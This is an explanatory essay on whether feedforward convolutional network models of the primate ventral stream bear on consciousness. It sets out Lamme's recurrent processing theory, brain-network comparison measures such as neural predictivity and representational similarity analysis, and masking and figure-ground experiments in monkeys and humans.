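# Feedforward models of the visual system and the recurrent processing theory of consciousness

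## Background: the visual pathway, network models and how the two are compared

Deep feedforward networks are computer models that process an image in a single pass through a fixed series of stages and output a label for the object it shows. Neuroscientists also use them as models of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition in humans and other primates, because the numbers inside a network trained to name objects predict how neurons in those areas respond to pictures. Recurrent processing theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that the first wave of activity through the visual areas is unconscious and that conscious seeing begins when later and earlier areas exchange signals. A feedforward network has no such exchange, so it is unclear how much we can learn about consciousness from its resemblance to the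 brain.

The inference at issue runs as follows:

1. The features of a trained network (the numbers its internal units produce for an image) predict activity in inferotemporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the ventral stream.
2. IT supports conscious object vision.
3. So the network may share with the brain something that matters for consciousness.

Although the conclusion is hedged, it requires an assumption beyond the two premises, that good prediction is a sign of shared mechanism. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), which dealt with object recognition, started from roughly that assumption, holding that the networks most similar to the brain in function will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. A conclusion about consciousness also requires the assumption that the mechanism a network shares with IT is among those on which experience depends. Recurrent processing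 theory denies this of a single forward pass.

### The ventral stream

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and enter the cortex in area V1, at the back of the head. From there they travel to V2, then V4, then IT, which lies along the temporal lobe. V1 neurons respond to simple local properties, such as the orientation of a bar at one place in the visual field. In one standard model, V2 neurons combine several of these orientation signals within a patch of the image. V4 and IT neurons respond to more complex combinations of features, and *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes the processing there as still poorly understood. V1, V2 and V4 each contain a map of the visual field. IT has a crude map at its posterior end, but researchers have not found one further forward.

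The format of the information changes along the pathway. A dog seen from the left and the same dog seen from the front produce very different patterns on the retina, and either pattern may be closer to that of some other object than to the other view of the dog. No weighted sum of retinal signals can separate all views of the dog from all views of everything else, but a weighted sum of signals from IT can. DiCarlo and colleagues review experiments in which a simple classifier, given the spike counts of a few hundred IT neurons, accurately identifies the object despite changes in its position, size and background. A typical IT neuron responds to many different objects, so an object's identity can be read only from the activity of many neurons together.

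The evidence for the second premise of the inference comes from interventions. Damaging or temporarily inactivating IT can impair an animal's ability to tell complex objects apart, and people with temporal lobe damage sometimes lose the ability to recognise particular kinds of object. Artificially stimulating IT neurons in monkeys biases what the animals report seeing. DiCarlo and colleagues note that the deficits after lesions are not always severe and that some studies found none, perhaps because the animals could solve the task in another way. The findings are still good evidence that IT contributes to object vision, but they do not establish whether IT activity is sufficient for a conscious experience, or whether only some phases of that activity matter.

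Those phases are short. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* gives a mean latency of 66 ms after image onset for monkey V1, a figure from earlier recordings by Schmolesky and colleagues. DiCarlo and colleagues put the lag between the mean first responses of successive areas at about 10 ms, and say that a first wave of image-selective activity is present in much of IT by about 100 ms. For humans, *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reports that the signal reaches V1 in 55–70 ms. *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* instead estimates when the response in each area peaks. The monkey values for V2 and V4 in the table come from adding the 10 ms lag to the V1 figure.

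| Area | First response in monkeys, approximate mean | Time to peak in humans, estimated from brain imaging |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 66 ms | 50–110 ms |
| V2 | 76 ms | 50–120 ms |
| V4 | 86 ms | 70–170 ms |
| IT | 100 ms | 80–200 ms (VO, a late area in the human ventral stream) |

The monkey column doesn't show how widely response times vary. Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, found robust responses in posterior IT as early as 60 to 90 ms. The stages also overlap in time. Early areas are probably still active when the first signals reach IT, so feedback from IT can act on ongoing activity.

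Three kinds of connection carry this traffic. Feedforward connections run from a lower area to a higher one, leaving the upper layers of the six-layered cortex and ending in layer 4 of the next area. Feedback connections run from the lower layers of the higher area to the upper and lower layers of the area below it. Lateral connections link neurons within one area, so the area's output influences its own later activity. "Recurrent processing" refers to processing through lateral and feedback connections. The "feedforward sweep" is the first wave of activity from lower to higher areas, before signals return. According to *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, it can activate category-selective neurons within 150 ms without leading directly to conscious perception. The sweep may not be strictly feedforward, since DiCarlo and colleagues take the first wave in IT to reflect both feedforward traffic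 between areas and some processing inside each area, which may well include short local loops.

### Convolutional networks

The usual feedforward model of the ventral stream is a convolutional network. Its first layer holds a set of filters, small grids of weights a few pixels on a side. The network slides each filter over the image, and at every position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives a large number wherever the image has an edge of the right orientation. A nonlinearity turns negative results into zeros, and pooling keeps, for example, only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the output less sensitive to exact position. Each later layer applies its own filters to the output of the layer before it. At the top, the network computes one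 weighted sum per object category and outputs the category with the largest sum.

The network learns its weights from labelled photographs. An algorithm compares the network's answers with the labels and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. AlexNet, the eight-layer network of Krizhevsky and colleagues that set off the wide use of such models in 2012, is a standard example. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared monkey recordings with a version of AlexNet trained on about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, with further training on a set of 1,000 categories. Cadieu and colleagues point out that natural primate development may be nothing like this training.

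The general plan of alternating filters and pooling owes something to biology, since it resembles the simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described in visual cortex. But training uses labels and no neural recordings. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, therefore call it surprising that the middle layers of these networks partly account for how neurons in the middle of the ventral stream respond, even to images the network has never processed.

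A feedforward network gives one fixed set of numbers for a static image, and each unit turns its input into an output in a single step. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) note that in neurons, charges and neurotransmitters take time to move and ion channels take time to open, so even a chain of neurons with no loops would settle gradually into its response to a still picture. A response that changes over time therefore does not by itself prove recurrence. But responses in IT can change in ways that go beyond gradual settling. Issa and colleagues showed monkeys arrangements of face parts that drove posterior IT about equally at first. Between 60 and 90 ms, 66% of the sites they recorded there responded more to arrangements consistent with a real face, but between 100 and 130 ms only 34% did. The population's preference reversed although the picture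 stayed the same, and simulated circuits with only feedforward and local connections failed to reproduce the pattern across the stages of IT.

Most comparisons with networks remove this problem by averaging the response over time. Cadieu and colleagues showed each image for 100 ms and counted the spikes at each recording site between 70 and 170 ms after onset, which gave one number per site per image to compare with the network's one number per feature. That window includes the first wave and much of what follows. The choice of window matters because Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical...*, found that the fit was much better early in the response than late.

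### Neural predictivity

A network has thousands of features and an electrode picks up one neuron or a small cluster, with no given correspondence between them. Neural predictivity gets round this with a regression. For each neuron, the experimenter looks for weights such that

predicted response = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + b

where f₁ to fₖ are the network's features for an image and b is a constant. The network itself stays as it was; only the weights of this final sum depend on the neural data.

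A close fit is easy to get with so many weights, so it means little. Cadieu and colleagues used 1,960 images and 4,096 features from AlexNet, so their regression had more weights than images and could have matched the recorded responses by chance. To guard against this, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They also fitted the weights on 80% of the images and tested the predictions on the remaining 20%, repeating this for ten random splits. Kubilius and colleagues used a related method, fitting on 90% of the images and testing on 10%. Both studies computed their scores only from the test images.

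The highest possible score on this test is below 100% because a neuron fires different numbers of spikes when the same image is repeated, and no model given only the image can predict the difference. To estimate this ceiling, the experimenter splits the repeated presentations of each image into two halves, averages the responses within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across images. The Spearman–Brown correction, 2h/(1 + h), converts this half-data correlation h into the reliability of the full average. If noise is independent of the image, the reliability equals the share of the variance in the averaged responses that the images cause, which is called the explainable variance. Dividing the share of the variance that a model predicts by the explainable variance gives the noise-corrected score.

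Suppose the two halves of a neuron's data correlate at 0.5625, which gives a reliability of (2 × 0.5625)/(1 + 0.5625) = 0.72. If the network's predictions on held-out images correlate with the neuron's averaged responses at 0.6, the network predicts 0.6² = 36% of all variance, and the corrected score is 0.36/0.72 = 50%. With a reliability of 0.9, the same correlation would give a corrected score of only 40%. Publications also differ in the scale they use. Kubilius and colleagues report the median correlation over neurons, and a correlation of 0.6 looks more impressive than "36% of the variance", although the two are equivalent.

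On the corrected scale, the best network of Cadieu and colleagues missed over 40% of the explainable variance in IT. When they used recordings from V4 in place of network features, they predicted IT about equally well, although V4 activity is far worse than either the network or IT at supporting object classification. The site-by-site scores of V4 and the best network correlated at only 0.48, compared with 0.96 for the two best networks, so two systems can reach similar overall scores by capturing partly different aspects of IT responses. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) likewise found many distinct models effectively tied in their alignment with the brain. *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* argues that the field adopted predictivity as a proxy for the quality of a brain model without settling what quality is.

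### Representational similarity analysis

The second common measure, representational similarity analysis, avoids the regression. It tests whether the images that evoke similar activity in one system also do so in another. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. For every pair of images, one takes the two patterns of activity across all recorded sites, or across all units of a network layer, and computes their dissimilarity, often as 1 minus their correlation. The results fill a square table with zeros on the diagonal, where each image is compared with itself. As *Representational geometry* explains, two such tables can be compared directly, without matching individual neurons to units.

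Suppose there are three images: a dog on grass, a cat on a sofa and a car on grass. The dissimilarities below are invented.

| Pair | IT | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cat and car | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Network A's values are all lower than IT's, but they fall in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two columns is 1. Network B seems to group the pictures by background. It represents the two with grass as nearly the same, and its rank correlation with IT is −0.5. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing ranks because there is seldom reason to expect the dissimilarities in a model to be proportional to those in brain data. Three images are too few for a real test, because three pairs can fall in only six orders and one random network in six would match IT's order perfectly. The 49 objects used by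 Cadieu and colleagues give 1,176 pairs.

The two measures can disagree because regression can weight some features heavily and ignore others, while the dissimilarity table uses the features unchanged. Cadieu and colleagues ran both on the same recordings. With the raw features, every network differed from IT by more than noise could explain. When they first fitted the features to IT by regression and then built the tables from the predicted responses, the tables for the two best networks matched IT's as closely as tables from two halves of the IT sites matched each other. So the networks contained the information needed to reproduce IT's similarity structure, but weighted it differently, and the fitting adjusted the weights.

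### Phenomenal and access consciousness

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "consciousness" in 1995, and the inference could use either. Phenomenal consciousness is having an experience, such as the look of a red traffic light to the driver who sees it. Access consciousness is having the content available for report, reasoning and the control of action, so that the driver can say that the light is red and can brake. The two usually occur together, and philosophers and neuroscientists dispute whether one can occur without the other. The interventions on IT described above bear primarily on access, because they change a monkey's choice or a patient's ability to recognise and name things. The recordings behind the scores of Cadieu and colleagues bear on consciousness less directly. Their monkeys looked at a small dot while pictures appeared at five per second, and reported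 nothing, so there is no record of whether they saw the objects, in either sense, during the activity that the networks predict.

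## What recurrent processing theory claims

According to recurrent processing theory, seeing consists of signals passing back and forth between visual areas. If this is right, a recording of those signals is evidence that an animal saw a picture, even if it gave no report, like the monkeys studied by Cadieu and colleagues. Victor Lamme has worked on the theory since 2000 and has changed parts of it, so some of the claims below belong only to certain versions.

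### From the first wave to report

The theory began when Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, analysed how soon neurons in different visual areas respond to an image. They concluded that the feedforward sweep reaches many areas quickly but is "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness", and that "in many cases" a stimulus needs recurrent processing before it can enter consciousness. Lamme drops these qualifications in his contribution to *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), a collection of statements from defenders of five theories, where he writes that the sweep is unconscious no matter how deep into the brain it goes.

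In Lamme's account, the feedforward sweep extracts features such as orientation, colour and motion in roughly the first 100 ms. It may reach the motor areas of the frontal lobe, where the brain prepares actions, at about 200 ms. Around the same time, recurrent processing begins between higher and lower visual areas, and Lamme thinks the experience of seeing occurs at this stage. If the recurrent processing then spreads to frontal and parietal cortex, the person can attend to the object, hold it in working memory and say that it was there.

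Lamme (2015) argues in *The Crack of Dawn* that a brain could register a face without the person seeing anything, because a face-selective neuron does much less than a person who sees a face. At first, the neuron only distinguishes faces from everything else, and it responds in much the same way whatever the face's colour, size or identity. Someone who sees a friend's face takes in its shape, colour, expression and identity together. Categories can still affect behaviour without awareness. For example, a 7 made invisible by a mask speeds up or slows down a person's judgement of whether the next digit is above or below 5.

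Face neurons in monkeys begin to separate viewpoints and expressions about 50 ms after they first distinguish faces from non-faces, and identity regardless of viewpoint after some 200 ms. Lamme attributes these finer distinctions to recurrent exchange with other areas. The delay alone doesn't prove this, and in the 2025 statement he grants that parallel forward pathways running at different speeds could mimic feedback. He therefore relies on a different late signal, in V1, which experiments with lesions to higher areas in monkeys have traced to feedback.

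### Necessary, or also sufficient?

Lamme makes two claims that require different evidence. The first is that recurrent processing is necessary for conscious vision. The second is that recurrent processing among the visual areas is sufficient for it, which implies that a person can consciously see an object even if the signals never involve frontal cortex and the person denies having seen it.

If recurrent processing is necessary for consciousness, we can't infer that a feedforward network is conscious from its match with IT. Whether recurrent processing is also sufficient matters more for networks with loops, because if it is, the right kind of recurrence would be evidence of experience.

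In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, Lamme (2006) saw growing acceptance that recurrent processing is necessary for consciousness, but thought that whether it is sufficient was a much harder question. The case for necessity rests largely on experiments in which masking, magnetic stimulation or anaesthesia disrupts the later recurrent signals but leaves the feedforward sweep mostly intact. In *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*, Tsuchiya and van Boxtel (2010) questioned both claims. They suggested that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone, and pointed to recordings that show recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects the viewer cannot see.

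A single case of recurrence without reported awareness would seem to refute the claim that recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, and Lamme describes two candidates. In the first, monkeys reported whether a textured figure was present, and the experimenters made them more cautious about reporting one by raising the number of trials with no figure. Recurrent signals in V1 then also appeared on trials where the monkey failed to report a figure that was present. In the second, people watched a stream of letters for white vowels while textured squares sometimes appeared around it. Half of them later said they had seen no squares, yet brain recordings showed that the squares had set off recurrent interactions between several visual areas.

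Lamme denies that either finding refutes his claim. He argues that the extra trials changed the monkey's willingness to respond but may not have changed what it saw, and that the people watching letters may have seen the squares and forgotten them. These replies are reasonable, but they only defend the claim. Lamme still needs a positive reason to believe that local recurrence is enough for consciousness.

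Lamme's main argument is by elimination. When recurrence spans visual, frontal and parietal areas, people have experiences that they can report. Either the recurrence or the involvement of frontal and parietal areas could be what matters. Masked stimuli can activate frontal neurons without producing an experience, so Lamme concludes that recurrence is what matters. But the masking results show only that frontal activity is not enough by itself. They are just as compatible with the view that experience needs both recurrence and frontal involvement, which is close to what his main opponents believe.

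A further argument concerns learning. Connections between neurons change when both cells are active at once, and recurrent processing creates that condition. In 2006 Lamme inferred that stimuli which evoke recurrence change the brain, while those that evoke only a forward sweep leave no lasting trace, and he suggested that we need consciousness to learn. By 2015 he called the link controversial, because many cases had been reported of people learning from stimuli they were not aware of. He thought that in some of these cases people might have experienced the stimulus without attending to it.

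### Why Lamme lets neural evidence overrule report

Both of Lamme's replies depend on setting aside what the subject reports. He defends this with the case of split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The right hemisphere processes an object on the patient's left, but in most people it cannot speak, so the patient says that nothing was there. Yet the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can draw the object, pick it out from a row of others or match it to a word.

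Whether the split-brain patient saw the object depends on the test used. Judged by speech, the patient did not see it. Judged by drawing, it is hard to deny that the patient did, since it seems strange to draw a thing without seeing it. Lamme argues that the behaviour cannot settle which test to use. Anyone who relies on speech has already assumed that consciousness requires language, and their conclusion that the right hemisphere is unconscious follows from that assumption.

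Researchers have been similarly inconsistent about whether the ability to locate an object is evidence of consciousness. People with blindsight, who have damage to V1, deny seeing objects in part of the visual field but can often point to them, and researchers class the pointing as unconscious. Yet when people with neglect, usually after damage to parietal cortex, fail to look at or handle objects on one side, researchers have taken that failure as a sign that the objects do not reach consciousness.

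Lamme proposes starting from undisputed cases. An alert person who describes a face in detail sees it. A person under anaesthesia does not see a stimulus, nor does someone who tries hard to detect a well-masked one and fails. Researchers can then look for the neural features that separate these cases and use them to judge the disputed ones. Lamme compares this to classifying dolphins. A dolphin swims like a fish, but biologists class it as a mammal because they learned from clear examples that breathing and reproduction matter more than swimming.

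In 2006 Lamme asked only that neural and behavioural evidence stand on an "equal footing". In *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010), he argued that neural evidence should outrank both behaviour and introspection.

The undisputed cases cannot establish everything he wants them to, though. When someone describes a face, the visual areas exchange signals with one another and with frontal cortex. When a mask hides the face, both exchanges fail. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show whether consciousness depends on the first exchange or the second, and that is the question at issue when a person fails to notice a square. The dolphin comparison has less of this problem, because many animals undisputedly swim without being fish.

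The theory may also be hard to test. Lamme accepts that it would be false if recurrent processing occurred for information a person was not conscious of, but only once lapses of attention, memory and report had been ruled out. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that nothing except recurrence itself is then left to show that phenomenal consciousness is present. A conscious experience without recurrence would also refute the theory, and a test for this is easier to imagine. Lamme suggests using drugs or light-controlled neurons to block feedback connections selectively.

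### Two schemes with four stages

Lamme has divided visual processing into four stages in two ways. The earlier scheme, which he still used in the 2025 statement, classifies brain activity by both how far signals travel and whether they only go forward.

| | Shallow: within visual areas | Deep: as far as frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Stage 1: features and categories, unconscious | Stage 2: prepared responses and some cognitive control, unconscious |
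| Recurrent | Stage 3: seeing, or phenomenal consciousness | Stage 4: knowing that one sees, or access consciousness |

In this scheme, attention determines how deep the signals go, but not whether there is an experience. Lamme can therefore hold that some deep processing is unconscious and some unattended processing is conscious.

In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme (2020) sorts stimuli by how visible they are to the person and asks which visual functions still work at each level of visibility.

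| Stage | Typical case | Visual functions at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully invisible | Anaesthesia, or a mask so strong that detection is at chance | Extracting features and assigning categories |
| 2. Subjectively invisible | Blindsight and most masking: the person denies seeing but does better than chance | The same, plus interactions between nearby features and some inference beyond the stimulus |
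| 3. Unattended | The person's attention is on something else | The same, plus grouping features into objects and separating figure from background |
| 4. Attended | The person sees the object clearly and reports it | Nothing more in vision itself, but attention, memory and report now operate on the result |

The two schemes are easy to confuse because both put the start of conscious seeing between stages 2 and 3, but they define stages 1 and 2 differently. Some masked stimuli briefly activate frontal and motor areas even though the viewer detects them no better than chance. Such a stimulus belongs to stage 2 in the earlier scheme, because the feedforward sweep reaches those areas, but to stage 1 in the 2020 scheme, because it is fully invisible.

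Recurrent processing theory disagrees with other theories mainly over unattended stimuli. In global workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene defends, information becomes conscious when a network spread over frontal, parietal and other areas amplifies it and makes it available across the brain. Information about an unattended square has not been amplified in this way, so Dehaene would call it preconscious, meaning that the person could become conscious of it but is not yet. Higher-order theories hold that a visual state, however detailed, is unconscious unless the brain represents or monitors that state in some way. Lamme objects that both theories add what a person needs to remember or report an experience, but do not explain why colour, shape and position come together in one percept. In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues describe, Dehaene replied that a theory of consciousness need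 not explain how the brain organises what we see, only what makes some of that organisation conscious. Stephen Fleming, who spoke for higher-order theories, worried that a very counterintuitive account of consciousness might no longer be about the thing we wanted to explain.

### Perceptual organisation

In 2006 Lamme suggested that consciousness could be defined as recurrent processing. In 2020 he instead asked which visual function appears when conscious seeing does, and answered that it is perceptual organisation, the grouping of features into objects and the separation of figure from background.

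Lamme's standard example is a field of short lines that all slant one way, except in a square region where they slant the other way. The square has no outline and is no brighter than the rest, but people see it lying on top of a background. A neuron in V1 receives input from a patch of the image only about one degree across, and the experimenter can make the lines in this patch the same whether it belongs to the square or to the background. The neuron responds identically in the two cases for about 100 ms, then fires more strongly if the patch is part of the square. Its response now depends on what lies outside the patch, a change Lamme calls contextual modulation. For a square four degrees wide, he estimates that the information has to cross about 20 mm of cortex.

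The argument for perceptual organisation works by excluding visual functions that still operate when a person sees nothing, since these cannot be sufficient for seeing. This rules out feature extraction and categorisation, which continue under anaesthesia and masking, as well as some brightness illusions. Contextual modulation of the kind just described disappears under anaesthesia and masking but persists when a person's attention is elsewhere. Lamme concedes that this is a correlation, and that it is hard in practice to show that a function is both necessary and sufficient for an experience.

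Lamme, following Pieter Roelfsema, distinguishes base grouping, which he treats as unconscious, from incremental grouping. In base grouping, neurons combine features through fixed forward connections. For example, some neurons respond to a particular orientation moving in a particular direction. Incremental grouping has to combine the activity of many separate neurons, as with the textured square. The deeper units of a convolutional network also combine features through fixed forward connections, so most of what such a network does looks like base grouping.

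Lamme often makes the same point with a camera. In a talk covered by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Why Do People, But Not Cameras, Consciously See?* (2014), he noted that a camera can find a face, name it and wait until everyone smiles, yet we don't think it sees anything. In the camera, the pixels and the face detector work independently. When a person sees a face, the brain areas that register its category interact with those that register its colour and shape. The example explains well what Lamme means by integration, but it is weaker as an argument because, as he acknowledges, it assumes that cameras don't see. It also doesn't settle whether a device that separated figure from background without any loops would see. That depends on whether the theory concerns the function or the physical connections.

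A plain black line on white paper poses a problem because we see it even though there seems to be nothing to organise. Neurons in V1 can detect the line and its slant within a few spikes. Lamme replies that many visual areas represent the line at different spatial scales, and that only recurrent exchange combines these representations into one precise line set against its background. He adds that lines are easier to mask than faces, which suggests that seeing them takes more processing than one would expect. This is plausible, but it stretches the meaning of "organisation" a long way. If seeing even a single line requires organisation, that function becomes harder to distinguish from recurrence in general.

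### The missing ingredient

Recurrence is common in nervous systems. Neurons in the spinal cord interact recurrently, and some neurons in a deeply unconscious brain presumably do too. If any recurrence were sufficient for experience, the spinal cord would have experiences. Lamme (2018), in *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, called this the problem of the missing ingredient: something must distinguish the recurrence that produces experience from the recurrence that doesn't. Without such a distinction, the theory tends towards panpsychism, the view that experience is present throughout nature, even in very simple things.

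One answer, which Lamme had already set out in *The Crack of Dawn*, is that the exchange must extend far enough in space and last long enough. He cites work by King and colleagues that measured how much information electrical signals at pairs of points on the scalp shared in patients with severe brain injuries. Sharing between points at least 10 cm apart distinguished patients with some remaining consciousness from those in a vegetative state, largely regardless of where in the brain it took place. Although distance and duration vary continuously, Lamme points out that recurrent systems can switch abruptly from one state to another, so consciousness could still have a sharp boundary rather than being a matter of degree.

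Such a threshold excludes the spinal cord but admits other odd candidates for consciousness. Lamme wondered in a footnote whether a 10 cm piece of cortex kept alive in a dish might be conscious. In another footnote, he speculated that speed and size might also matter, so that the same exchange of information would produce no sensation if it ran much more slowly, as in a plant, or much faster, as in a supercomputer. He gave no independent reason why experience should depend on speed.

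Perceptual organisation is a better candidate for the missing condition, since it specifies what recurrence has to achieve and excludes reflex loops in the spinal cord, which don't group features into objects. But it doesn't settle how much recurrence is enough. Lamme originally required feedback to reach V1 but no longer does. In 2025 he accepted that the theory still needs to specify what kind of interactions matter and how extensive they must be. Mudrik and Lucia Melloni, who moderated the debate, asked whether feedback from V2 to V1 is enough or the loop must include the whole visual system up to IT. They also asked how the result could be a single experience when feedback between neighbouring areas arrives sooner than feedback from distant ones.

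## Experiments on awareness: does seeing depend on feedback?

Experiments on this question compare brain activity when a person or monkey sees a stimulus with activity when the same stimulus goes unseen. To show that recurrent processing is necessary for seeing, an experimenter has to remove it, leave the feedforward sweep intact, and find that the subject no longer sees the stimulus. To show that it is sufficient, the experimenter needs a case in which recurrent processing continues although the subject reports nothing, and some reason to think the subject had the experience anyway. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, explains why evidence for one claim cannot replace evidence for the other. If a brain state is sufficient but not necessary for pain, a doctor cannot conclude from its absence that a patient feels no pain, because some other state might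 produce pain too.

### Late signals in monkey V1

Much of the evidence that seeing requires feedback comes from experiments with the textured square described earlier. After about 100 ms, V1 neurons respond more strongly to the square than to the background. Lamme and his colleagues looked for this late signal in monkeys that could not see the square or did not respond to it.

*Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998) compared recordings from monkeys when awake and under anaesthesia. The awake monkeys kept their eyes still while looking at figures defined by the orientation or motion of their texture. Under anaesthesia, the late difference between the neurons' responses to figure and background disappeared, but the neurons remained as selective as before for features within their own patch of the image.

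The theory predicts this result, but an anaesthetic acts on the whole brain, so it could abolish consciousness and the late V1 signal independently. The choice of drug may also matter. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure-ground signals in area V4, starting at 79 ms, in monkeys given fentanyl. These signals may have remained because fentanyl relieves pain without removing consciousness, unlike the isoflurane used in the 1998 experiment. Alternatively, isoflurane may block feedback from V4 to V1, removing the signal from V1 in particular. Only the first explanation connects the V4 signal to consciousness.

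Some effects of context survive anaesthesia. In *Integration*, a section of *The Crack of Dawn*, Lamme notes that short-range interactions between V1 neurons persist. Some of the neural changes that accompany an image becoming invisible also persist. When the two eyes receive conflicting images, one image can vanish from view, and neurons in visual cortex may respond less to it. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found a small reduction of this kind in V1 of both awake and anaesthetised monkeys. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* reports a large one in 127 cells from five anaesthetised mice. A neural change that accompanies the disappearance of an image in an awake animal can therefore also occur in an animal that presumably sees nothing. The figure-ground signal is a better candidate for a signal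 tied to seeing, because it disappeared under anaesthesia.

Backward masking can make a stimulus invisible while the animal stays awake. *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002) reports an experiment in which monkeys had to look towards a textured square that appeared to the left or right of centre and was followed by a mask of randomly placed squares. When the mask began 50 ms or less after the square, the monkeys chose the correct side no more often than chance, and V1 showed no late figure-ground signal. At longer intervals, both their accuracy and the signal recovered. V1 neurons responded strongly to the orientation of the lines in the texture even when the monkeys performed at chance.

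A mask changes what the animal is shown, so Supèr and colleagues looked for misses on trials with an unmasked figure. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), monkeys had to move their eyes to a figure if one appeared and keep looking straight ahead on the 20% of trials without one. They also kept looking ahead on about 8% of the trials with a figure, and on these misses the activity after 100 ms that distinguishes figure from background was absent.

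Whether a monkey misses a figure also depends on its decision criterion, meaning how much evidence it requires before it responds. As described earlier, late signals appeared on misses too once the monkeys had become more cautious. Late V1 activity may be part of the evidence that the monkey uses. A monkey with a low criterion would then miss a figure only when this activity fails to develop, while one with a high criterion would also miss figures when the activity is moderate. This would explain both results whether or not the activity produces an experience. Treating the original misses as evidence that seeing requires late activity means assuming that the monkeys did not see the figures they failed to report, and Lamme rejects that assumption for the more cautious monkeys.

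### Where the late signal comes from

The timing of the late signal does not prove that it is feedback, because slow lateral connections within V1 could also produce a late response. According to *Integration*, feedback fibres conduct at about 3.5 metres per second, as fast as feedforward fibres, whereas lateral fibres within V1 are about ten times slower.

Lesions provide better evidence. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, V1 neurons first signal the orientation of the lines, then the edges of the square about 40 ms later, and the square as a whole after another 40 ms. Lamme and colleagues removed a belt of cortex around V1 and V2, including parts of V4 and of V5, an area that processes motion. Afterwards, V1 still responded more strongly at the square's edges, but the extra response to its interior disappeared. The edge signal can therefore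 arise within V1, or between V1 and V2, while the interior signal depends on higher areas.

Temporary inactivation has given less consistent results. Silencing part of V2 did not change short- and medium-range context effects in V1. Cooling V5 affected figure-ground signals in V1, but it changed the early part of the response, and the displays depended more on contrast than on long-range grouping. Lamme concludes that the late figure-ground signals depend on lateral and feedback connections together. His theory counts both as recurrent processing, so it is compatible with either, but the recordings are weaker evidence that seeing requires feedback in particular.

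### Masked figures and hidden faces in people

Fahrenfort and colleagues obtained similar masking results in people in 2007 using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme reported in *The spatiotemporal profile of cortical processing leading up to visual perception* (2008) that activity correlated with perception only after an initial feedforward volley, and that this activity then alternated between the back of the brain and frontal and parietal areas. These results can support the claim that local feedback is necessary for seeing, but not that it is sufficient, because the figures people saw evoked both local and widespread activity.

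Masks may also shorten or weaken the response to the target. Lamme noted in 2006 that a masked stimulus activates neurons only for about as long as it is on the screen. He also noted that a masked face is more visible the longer face-selective neurons stay active. Recurrent processing normally prolongs activity in higher areas, so seeing might depend on the prolonged activity, whatever causes it. Lamme suggested disrupting feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective neurons in IT. If those neurons kept firing and the subject still saw the face, feedback to V1 would not be necessary for seeing.

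A mask may hide a brief target because the response to the mask inhibits the response to the target, rather than because the mask interrupts feedback. Supèr and Romeo (2012), in *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*, simulated this inhibition in spiking neurons, and their model reproduced several findings from masking experiments. This does not show that the brain works the same way, but it means that the loss of visibility under a mask is not in itself evidence of lost feedback.

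*Integration* describes a 2012 experiment in which Fahrenfort and colleagues made faces invisible without showing a mask after them. They showed each eye an image of a face made of textured lines, with the lines oriented differently for each eye. When the brain combined the images, the face disappeared. Other combinations of orientations left it visible. The fusiform face area, a face-selective region in humans, distinguished faces from other stimuli equally well whether or not the faces were visible. But only visible faces produced strong interactions between this region and earlier visual areas, along with more synchronised rhythms in the EEG.

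This is some of the better evidence that feedback is necessary for seeing, because a general weakening of the response would probably have made the face area worse at its task. However, the statistical measures of interaction show only that activity in two places varied together more closely when people saw the face. They do not establish that signals travelled from the higher area to the lower ones, or that those signals caused the experience.

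Tsuchiya and van Boxtel object in *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* that we may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone. The speed with which people categorise scenes would not show this, since the brain registered the category "face" for the hidden faces even though nobody saw one. People might still have a sparse conscious impression of, say, a beach before recurrent processing begins. To find out, researchers would have to block recurrent processing and ask people whether they still had the impression.

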